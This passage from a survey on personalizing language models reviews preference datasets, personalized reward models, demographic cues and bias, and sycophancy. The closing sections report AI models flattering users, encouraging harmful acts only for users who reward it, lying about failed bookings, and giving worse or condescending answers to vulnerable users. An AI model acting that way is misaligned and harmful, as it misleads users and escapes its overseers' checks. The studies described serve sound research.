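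Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built *PersonalLLM* to simulate users with less obvious tastes. For each of 10,402 prompts, they collected responses from eight strong models and scored them with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of the ten scores, so researchers can create any number of users and control how alike they are. In populations of 1,000 users, a majority shared a favorite response for only about half of the prompts. When the researchers instead gave a reward model 500 written personas, a majority shared a favorite for almost 90%. They don't claim that their simulated users behave like real people, and they present the dataset as a place to develop methods.

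A higher score in PersonalLLM doesn't necessarily come from personalization. When Zollo and colleagues put responses that a user liked into Llama-3-8B's prompt, its answers scored higher with that user. But its answers also improved when the examples were responses the user disliked, falsely labeled as liked. All eight responses came from stronger models, so the examples probably improved its answers in general.

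Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, which real people aren't. In the study described earlier in which ten people judged the same pairs three days apart, they repeated 68% of their choices. Someone who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time would give matching answers with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

If the two answers are independent, even a perfect model of these people's tastes could predict at most about 80% of their choices. An accuracy of 75% would be close to the limit for them, but for a simulated user it would mean that the model made avoidable errors on a quarter of the choices.

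### Text that people wrote themselves

Instead of collecting ratings, researchers can use what people have already written. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) builds seven tasks from such records. In three of them, a model predicts a choice, such as the star rating that goes with a person's review. In the other four, it writes a news headline, a paper title, an email subject line or a tweet as a particular person would. For paper titles, the model gets an abstract and the author's other papers, about 90 on average. Its score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words its title shares with the real one.

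This gives a test of what someone actually wrote, but the text depends on the subject as well as the person. Salemi and colleagues included a useful control, in which the model saw an example from a randomly chosen stranger:

| ROUGE-1 after fine-tuning | Paper titles | Email subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.418 | 0.379 |
| A stranger's text, picked at random | 0.408 | 0.473 |
| The person's own text, picked at random | 0.409 | 0.486 |
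| The person's own text closest to the request | 0.440 | 0.586 |

For paper titles, a random paper by the same author helped no more than a stranger's. The benefit came from finding one of the author's papers that had similar wording, usually on a related subject. For email subject lines, a stranger's example accounted for almost half the total gain, presumably because it showed the model what subject lines in this collection look like.

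| Dataset | Users | Data per user | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | Median of 19 comparisons | Ratings in their own conversations |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | Median of 67 comparisons | Choices among four responses |
| UltraFeedback-P | 2 or 4 simulated | As much as needed | A score for one attribute |
| PersonalLLM | Any number, simulated | As much as needed | A weighted sum of ten reward models |
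| LaMP paper titles | About 14,700 authors | About 90 past papers | The author's real title |

### Two good answers for one user

When one response in a pair is better overall, a reward model can pick it without knowing anything about the user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such pairs in *Personalized RewardBench*. (Their benchmark is separate from Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench, which selects existing comparisons.) They took 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025). Each question comes from a different user, with about five points that this user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them.

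Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers had the faulty ones rewritten. On the user's own points, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Both kinds of answer scored well on the general measures of factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but the preferred answers scored higher on all three, averaging 4.9 to 5.0 compared with 4.3 to 4.7 for the rejected ones.

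Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the subject, though it may have had an advantage because it had written the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74% and GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%. When it was given the user's points, Gemini reached 98% to 99%.

The lower scores all came from judges that used no information about the user. If the answers differed only in their fit to the user, those judges should have scored about 50%. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal wishes match advice that is good for anyone, such as talking to one's supervisor about a problem at work. The gap in general quality probably helped too, and style may have as well. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" was 61% to 65% accurate. But paraphrasing the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about 2 points, which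 suggests that those models didn't rely on exact wording.

Each question belongs to one user, so it has only one correct answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score without adapting to anyone. A stricter test would include a second user who wants the opposite answer to the same question.

Information about the user was also hard to use. Putting the raw history in the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. When a trained model first predicted the user's points from the history, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 69% to 71% without a written profile, while VPL and PAL scored 51% to 57% with one. With an 8-billion-parameter base, however, VPL with profiles scored 63% to 71%, compared with 60% to 62% for Bradley–Terry. The benchmark has only one question per user, so neither VPL nor PAL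 was tested under its intended conditions.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They used six general reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and to train a small policy, then had a larger model grade the results against each user's points. The resulting rankings of the reward models correlated with the benchmark's ranking at 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for PersonalRewardBench. With only six models, about a quarter of random orderings would reach 0.37. The model with the lowest benchmark score came second in both tests.

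### From ranking responses to writing them

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether personalized rewards improve what a language model writes. They used reward-guided decoding because it doesn't require training a policy for each user. They tested LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and a baseline with a small network for each user, and compared them with pooled rewards on unseen users.

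Even at ranking responses, the personalized methods were less accurate than a pooled reward. On a subset of PRISM, the pooled reward was 77.9% accurate and the personalized ones scored between 52.8% and 74.3%. The subset had one comparison from each of 139 people, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way. On the full test set, the pooled reward scored 64.5% and the personalized ones 49.1% to 62.7%. Its lead over PReF, the best personalized method, fell from 3.6 points to 1.8. A second pooled reward, which averaged its score over all the tokens in a response, reached only 59.2%. Changing how the network turned text into a score therefore made a bigger difference than switching between the best pooled and personalized models.

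To see whether a reward can steer a policy, Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy. It is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score from the formula used for decoding:

$$s_u(x,y) = \sum_t \Big[\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x,y_{\le t})\Big]$$

Suppose Ben prefers a casual answer to a formal one, and the reward model's total reward for him is 1 point higher for the casual answer. If the policy's log-probability is 3 higher for the formal answer and $\lambda = 1$, the formal answer still gets the higher combined score, even though the reward model correctly predicted Ben's preference. The formula also depends on rewards for unfinished text, and these can be unreliable.

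On Reddit summaries, with a policy of 1.7 billion parameters, the two measures came out very differently:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Policy without a reward | – | 64.6% |

LoRe clearly worked here, and its policy accuracy was also about 81% with two smaller policies. The conditions suited it, since the stylistic preferences took one of two forms and each of the ten training users provided about 2,100 comparisons. PAL had the highest reward-model accuracy, 87.0%, but could not be used for guided decoding. Adding any of the other rewards in the table made the ranking worse than the policy's own ranking. Response length may explain part of that drop, because the scores with a reward are summed over tokens,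 which penalizes long responses, while the score without one is averaged.

Rezk and colleagues compare reward-model accuracy with policy accuracy using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two measures rank the methods identically and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.08 to 0.31 on summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. These figures are rough because each comparison included about eight methods. On PRISM, VPL had higher policy accuracy than the pooled reward with the two smaller policies, although its reward-model accuracy was almost 10 points lower. With the two larger policies, its policy accuracy was slightly lower than the pooled reward's.

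Policy accuracy still relies on existing responses. To test text the policy generates, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from LaMP's paper titles. The author's real title is the preferred response, and the title of a similar paper is the rejected one. The policy also writes its own title, which Rezk and colleagues compare with the real one. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, now out of 100, for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

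| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by a pooled reward | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Random examples from the author | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples from the author | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The pooled reward was 85.0% accurate at telling the two titles apart and LoRe was 65.6% accurate, yet their guided titles scored the same, so guidance evidently changed the text very little. A version of LoRe that alternates between updating the features and the weights also reached 85.0% accuracy, but its titles averaged only 41.1 with the 7B model, and their scores varied widely between training runs. With models of 3B or larger, putting the author's earlier titles in the prompt worked better than guidance with any of the rewards.

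### When a reward model grades text it guided

Some earlier studies of guided decoding reported large improvements. Rezk and colleagues attribute these to circular evaluation, in which the same reward model guides the decoding and scores the output. Guidance selects text that the reward model scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake, and the evaluation then counts those mistakes as successes.

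As an extreme case, suppose a reward model gives every response a random but fixed score. If a service generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response will outscore a seventeenth on the same reward model 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time, even though users would notice no improvement.

The same thing happened on Pref-LaMP. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but guidance raised the ROUGE score by only half a point with the 7B model. GenARM, a pooled reward model designed to score partial text, scored its own guided titles higher 99.8% of the time, although their ROUGE score was slightly lower than that of the unguided titles. When LoRe and VPL scored their own guided titles, the win rates were 74% and 48%. Ranking held-out responses avoids this problem because the reward model did not guide their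 generation.

### How far the negative results reach

Rezk and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer retrieved examples to personalized rewards for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Their evidence is narrower than this recommendation. Their reward models had 0.5 billion parameters or fewer, and they trained them without starting from an existing reward model, whereas the original LoRe experiments relied on a strong one. A larger reward model might have learned more from the same comparisons.

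They also changed PReF, which originally scored pairs of responses. Guided decoding needs a score for each response, so they rewrote the model and its starting values. The two versions are mathematically equivalent once trained, but the original had the simulated extra labels described earlier, which made its starting values more useful than they were with the real, sparse data. This is a fair test of how PReF performs on PRISM as it is, but it doesn't refute the original results. Rezk and colleagues report a more serious problem with LoRe, whose released code doesn't reproduce the published PRISM accuracy because of errors in preparing the data. The ten-point lead given earlier therefore shouldn't count as evidence.

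A reward model can guide decoding token by token, or it can score finished responses, as in best-of-N. Reward models are trained to score finished responses. Rezk and colleagues didn't test best-of-N because it is slow, so their results don't show that it fails.

Paper titles are also an odd test of personal taste. A title has to describe the paper, so a model can often reject another paper's title without knowing the author. That probably explains why the best pooled and personalized rewards both reached 85.0%. Word overlap also favors retrieval, since a similar paper by the same author is likely to contain some of the right technical terms. Retrieval also scored highest on BERTScore, which compares meaning, at 72.2 against 70.8 for the best guided titles from the 7B model. But the baselines didn't include examples from other people, which in LaMP had helped as much as random papers by the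 same author. Examples in the prompt clearly improved the titles, but they may not have made them more personal.

Later experiments support the finding about ranking. In the 2026 tests by Lee and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues described earlier, LoRe again did slightly worse than a pooled reward on unseen PRISM users. The researchers' own methods and P-GenRM did somewhat better than the pooled reward. These tests measured how well each method predicted people's choices, so they don't show whether the newer rewards would produce responses that users prefer.

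## Adapting to an identity the user never stated

A service can personalize a model deliberately by putting a user's past writing in the prompt, but a model can also adapt to things about the user that nobody has told it. If a user writes "colour" and asks how hot the oven should be for bread, the model may guess that they are British and answer in Celsius. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailoring the response to that inference.

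In implicit personalization, a cue such as a name, dialect or hobby leads the model to a guess about the user, and the guess changes the answer. The guess is a pattern in the model's activations, and the answer needn't mention it. A cue can also change the answer without any guess. For example, someone who has been chatting about budget travel may get a lower salary suggestion simply because the conversation was about saving money. This isn't implicit personalization in the strict sense, but the user can't tell the difference.

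Adapting to an inferred trait helps when the best answer depends on it, as when a British cook needs oven temperatures in Celsius or a child needs simpler wording. Adapting does harm when it changes the facts or the quality of the advice for no good reason, as when two people with the same job offer get different salary figures. Medicine has cases of both kinds, since age matters for some symptoms and not for others.

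### Changing only the name

To measure the effect of a cue, researchers keep the request $x$ fixed and change only the cue $c$. Models answer with some randomness, so the comparison is between averages over many answers:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\mid x, c=a\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\mid x, c=b\big]$$

Here $s(y)$ scores some property of the answer, such as its accuracy. This counterfactual test measures the whole effect of the cue, including any part that doesn't come from a guess about the user.

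OpenAI ran the test on ChatGPT, which can store a user's name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real chats, generated answers for users with different first names, and had a language model look for harmful stereotypes in the differences. Some differences arise by chance, so the researchers subtract the rate at which answers reverse a stereotype from the rate at which they fit it. Suppose ChatGPT answers a request for project ideas with engineering projects 60% of the time for John and 50% for Mary, and with teaching projects otherwise. A random pair of answers will fit the stereotype 30% of the time and reverse it 20% of the time, for a net rate of 10%.

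Across random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. Story writing had the highest rate, above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly by gender or race. Biases were roughly 3 to 12 times larger before reinforcement learning, so this stage of training appears to have made the models treat users more alike. The findings on race are less certain because the grading model agreed less with human raters about race. Names are a narrow cue, and the test leaves out differences in how people write and what they ask about.

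### Worse answers for some users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found a gap in the quality of models' answers. They put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and varied the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The biographies mostly stated these traits, so the experiment tests how a model responds to a stated identity, not whether it can guess one.

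On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave significantly fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers. The drops were smaller on science exam questions, and GPT-4's was not significant. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. When it refused less educated users, it used condescending or mocking language 44% of the time. In one refusal, it called the question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

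Language models wrote most of the biographies, and some were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The 2026 studies below don't repeat this test, so they can't show whether newer models have closed the gap.

### Real conversations before a fixed question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used more natural cues in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They placed real PRISM conversations before fixed questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. They designed the questions so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the medical ones.

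In some of these areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B responded significantly differently to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor and gave them more conservative answers on political facts. But the average salary gaps between groups were small, just over \$400 at most. The direction of bias also varied. On legal questions, the groups that did better with one model tended to do worse with the other.

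The number of significant differences is a poor indicator of their size. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of a "yes", which can shift without changing the answer, and they chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated the experiment with Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, added conversations from Community Alignment, and recorded the models' actual answers. Where group differences were significant, the suggested salaries for the most distinct groups were \$360 apart on average and \$571 at most. On yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 2.5 answers out of 50. But individual conversations could change the suggested salary by up to \$20,000.

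The subject of the conversation mattered more than the user's group. This table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma suggested after two PRISM users' conversations:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | \$1,494 | \$1,678 |
| Different groups | \$1,508 | \$1,681 |

Two users from the same group with the same broad topic get figures almost \$1,500 apart. A different topic adds about \$180 to that gap and a different group adds at most \$14, so most of the variation comes from something other than topic or group.

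Topics can still produce gaps between groups. Younger users talk more about job searches, and conversations about job searches lead to lower salary suggestions, so younger users get slightly lower figures even if the model infers nothing about their age. Topics explain only part of the gaps, since adding them to the researchers' statistical model reduced the influence of demographic traits by about 14%.

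### Different cues give different results

If a model responded to a user's demographic group itself, a name and a dialect associated with that group should change its answers in the same way. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law, and signaled race through first names, African American Vernacular English, real chat histories or a stated label.

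The type of cue affected answers more than the race it signaled. With the same type of cue, the changes in answers for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.66 across different types of cue for the same group. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave opposite results for which race got the higher salary or more favorable answer. So OpenAI's reassuring result for names may not hold for dialect.

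The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race. This table shows how often they answered "Black" when the cue pointed that way:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Chat history | below 2% | below 2% |

OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. This suggests that dialect affected the answers directly, without the model first inferring the user's race, although a model's reply about a user's race may not reflect everything it has inferred.

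### Reading the guess from activations

A linear probe looks for the guess inside the model. It is a small classifier that takes an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and estimates the probability that the user has some trait:

$$p = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\mathbf{h})$$

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. They had language models play users with known traits and added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another trait) after the last message. They then trained only the probe's weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ to predict the trait from the activation at the end of those words. On held-out conversations, the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

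An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore trained a second set of probes and used their weights to steer the model's activations. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

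Role-played users tend to be stereotyped, so a probe trained on them may partly detect stereotyped topics. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) avoided this by training probes on plain introductions that either stated a trait or left it out. They then wrote conversations about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian content, the probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral content. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

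The models rarely revealed these guesses when asked directly. When the user asked "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about K-pop and Korean street food. Stating an identity didn't always prevent wrong guesses. When users' hobbies didn't fit stereotypes of their stated gender, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

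Real conversations contain much weaker cues. In the 2026 study, probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 usually beat simple baselines but remained inaccurate. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, read PRISM conversations and guessed seven traits of the users. Gender and English proficiency were the only traits it guessed better than it would have by always choosing the most common group.

### Letting users see and change the guess

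Chen and colleagues used their probes to build TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that shows its current guesses about the user. The user can correct a guess, and the system then steers the model's activations and produces a new answer. Nineteen people tried it while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise program.

After six turns, the system's guesses about users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. Even a wrong guess could explain an answer, as when one man saw that the system was suggesting dresses because it had guessed he was a woman.

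Participants also used the controls to test how answers changed with different user attributes. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three found that answers became more detailed when they set gender to male. Participants knew which setting they had chosen and compared only a few answers, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

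Most participants wanted the dashboard, rating their wish to see the guesses 6.1 out of 7 and to use the controls 6.0. Five were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. Nearly all participants were students or researchers, so the ratings may not reflect what other users want.

### Suppress, disclose or ask

Suppressing guesses about a user's identity is most justified for questions about legal rights and salaries, where race should make no difference and users can't object to a guess they don't know about. The simplest method is to instruct the model to ignore the user's characteristics, but in the 2026 replication this worked only for political questions. In the 2025 experiments, using a probe to steer the model toward "no information" did no better, and answers often mentioned the stereotyped group even more.

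Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, had more success with film recommendations. They compared activations after matched conversations with and without a cue, and averaged the differences to get a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1. They then reduced that component while the model wrote:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h})$$

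Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component. Many of the strongest results used $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large, so those results reflect more than removal. In Mistral-7B, one such edit cut the share of films with a gender stereotype by 16.9 percentage points and left racial stereotypes almost unchanged. But stereotyped content fell significantly in only 7 of 18 tests, and only 3 of those left the other trait unaffected. Yan and colleagues also caution that removing age can prevent useful adaptation, such as choosing suitable films for a child.

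Disclosure lets users keep the useful adaptations and reject the rest. Neplenbroek and colleagues argued in 2025 that users should know when a model infers their identity and be able to control how that affects its answers. The TalkTuner dashboard shows that this is possible, at least for a small model and four traits. However, such a dashboard reveals only the traits that someone has built a probe for, so it would not have shown a job seeker that mentioning a job search had lowered the suggested salary.

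A model can ask about a user's identity instead of guessing, and most of the models above reliably recognize an identity once it is stated. But none of these studies tested whether asking leads to better answers. Asking also carries a risk, since users in the biography experiment got worse answers when their biographies gave a low level of education. It seems safer to ask about the need than the identity. If the model asks Ben whether his oven uses Celsius or Fahrenheit, it can answer his question without knowing where he is from.

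## Sycophancy and weakened safeguards

Asking Ben about his oven is safe because he knows the answer. But users also hold false beliefs, and a system that learns what pleases a user may learn to confirm those beliefs. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### When a false answer wins approval

Suppose a user's approval of an answer $y$ is

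$$r(y) = a\,T(y) + b\,A(y)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer is true, $A$ is 1 if it agrees with the user, and both are otherwise 0. The user values accuracy at $a$ and adds a bonus of $b$ for agreement. When the user's belief is true, the true answer earns both. When the belief is false, correcting it earns $a$ and confirming it earns $b$, so the false answer wins if $b > a$.

Training with a small $\beta$ exaggerates any difference in reward, as it does with a split in opinion. Suppose accuracy earns 2 points and the reference model confirms a false belief 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an agreement bonus of 1.5, the trained policy confirms it 0.2% of the time. A bonus of 2.5 raises that to 97%.

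Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version that allows for many possible answers. When training changes the policy only slightly, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When training changes it more, a few very high-scoring answers can determine whether agreement becomes more common. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the most flattering 10% score 3. Weaker training ($\beta = 2$) then makes agreement rarer, but stronger training ($\beta = 0.5$) makes it more common.

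They also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected them. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Sycophancy may also arise when nobody directly rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants its AI to look reliable to users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones. The company can then benefit from flattery, because answers close to what users already think get less scrutiny.

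### Does a personal reward raise the bonus?

Whether a personalized reward model is more sycophantic than a pooled one depends on why raters reward agreement. Some may find a supportive answer kinder, whatever they believe themselves. They would then favor agreement with the user in anyone's conversation, and pooling their judgments wouldn't remove that bias. Raters may also prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Pooling can cancel this second bias when most raters know the truth, whereas a personal reward preserves it.

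Suppose everyone values accuracy at 2 points and agreement with their own belief at 3, and one person in five believes a myth. Believers prefer the false answer by 1 point, and everyone else prefers the true one by 5. The false answer wins 15% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them scores it 1.7 points below the true answer, while one fitted to a believer scores it 1 point above.

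Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they haven't tested this. The nearest evidence is in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, where Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged responses as if they had written the requests, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

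That pattern is compatible with the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Much of the preference for agreement was for valid claims, where agreeing is appropriate. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. All three datasets are pooled, so they can't show how much a personal reward would add.

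### Training on users' feedback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behavior slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results.

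OpenAI used the thumbs ratings to train one model for everyone, so this case shows the danger of training on approval, not of personal rewards in particular. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that one default personality couldn't suit all of its 500 million weekly users, which is an argument for more personalization.

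A shared model can also learn to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It distinguished them by details in their background descriptions, even when no one was described as gullible.

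Average scores can easily miss this. Even if the model went from never encouraging the vulnerable 2% to always doing so, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points. In these experiments, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues also found the behavior hard to remove. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, had little effect on the behavior but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. But where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, filtering led it to talk users out of booking instead.

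The researchers chose settings where they expected problems and used no real users, so the results show that such targeting can emerge but don't measure how common it is. They expect that a separate adapter for each user would make the problem worse, but they didn't test this.

### Memory and long conversations

A model can become more agreeable without further training if its prompt contains information about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

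| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

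The memory profiles were summaries of the same conversations, yet they had a much larger effect on the first three models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize may matter more than the information itself. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so personalization doesn't explain all of its increase.

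*Recalling Too Well* (2026) likewise found more sycophancy with memory systems than with the raw chat history, across three such systems and five models. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store. Perhaps a short list of memories keeps a user's opinions without the conversation that gave them context.

In a newer study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages to invite such agreement, each suited to a synthetic persona, and tested 14 models on them. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

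A profile of someone else made little difference, and 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, mathematics and coding slightly reduced agreement. The increase therefore seems to come from the profile's content rather than the extra text. The profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when the unrelated text came between the profile and the message. These experiments measure how sensitive models are to a profile, but real users' messages may rarely invite agreement as strongly as the test messages do.

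Remembering a user's identity or claimed expertise can be risky, as can remembering their opinions. For example, a model may defer to a self-described expert who is wrong. *PersistBench* (2026) covers all three kinds of memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant will confirm a memory that it doesn't have.

### The same facts for every user

The biography experiment showed that a profile can also lower a model's factual accuracy when the user has expressed no opinion. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to vary its style, but not its facts, between users.

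During data collection, eight copies of the model answer the same question for personas from different social groups. The system compares the answers, points out factual disagreements and lets each copy revise its answer, for up to four rounds. The reward for copy $i$ is

$$r_i = T_i + \lambda_{\text{pref}}P_i - \lambda_{\text{cons}}\big|T_i-\bar T\big|$$

where $T_i$ scores truth, $P_i$ scores the match to the group's preferred style, and $\bar T$ is the average truth score across the copies. If six of eight answers are right and $\lambda_{\text{cons}} = 1$, a right answer loses 0.25 points and a wrong one loses 0.75. The penalty disappears if all eight are wrong, so the separate reward for truth is essential.

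The model then learns from the recorded answers, with more weight on those that received high rewards. The training objective also includes the logarithm of each group's total reward, so an improvement counts for more in a group whose total is low.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, before and after training, when the prompt stated the user's preferred style. The group gap is the average accuracy minus the worst-served group's accuracy.

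| Test | Accuracy | Group gap, in points | Match to preferred style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 32.8% → 46.7% | 6.1 → 3.3 | 69.1% → 69.9% |
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | 31.7% → 78.8% | 10.0 → 1.5 | 74.4% → 79.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.2% → 83.1% | 8.1 → 7.4 | 69.1% → 69.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 73.0% → 85.3% | 1.1 → 0.8 | 69.1% → 75.5% |

Accuracy improved on every test without making the style match worse. But the gap on MMLU-Pro barely changed, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it more, to 3.3 points. TriAlign did much better on that test when the prompt didn't state the preferred style, cutting the gap from 5.2 points to 0.5. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.1 points there is about two problems.

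The personas were synthetic, and GPT-4o both created the style preferences and judged whether answers met them. The tests also varied the user's social group but not their beliefs, so they don't show whether TriAlign would help when a user insists on a wrong answer.

### Harmful requests and unsuitable advice

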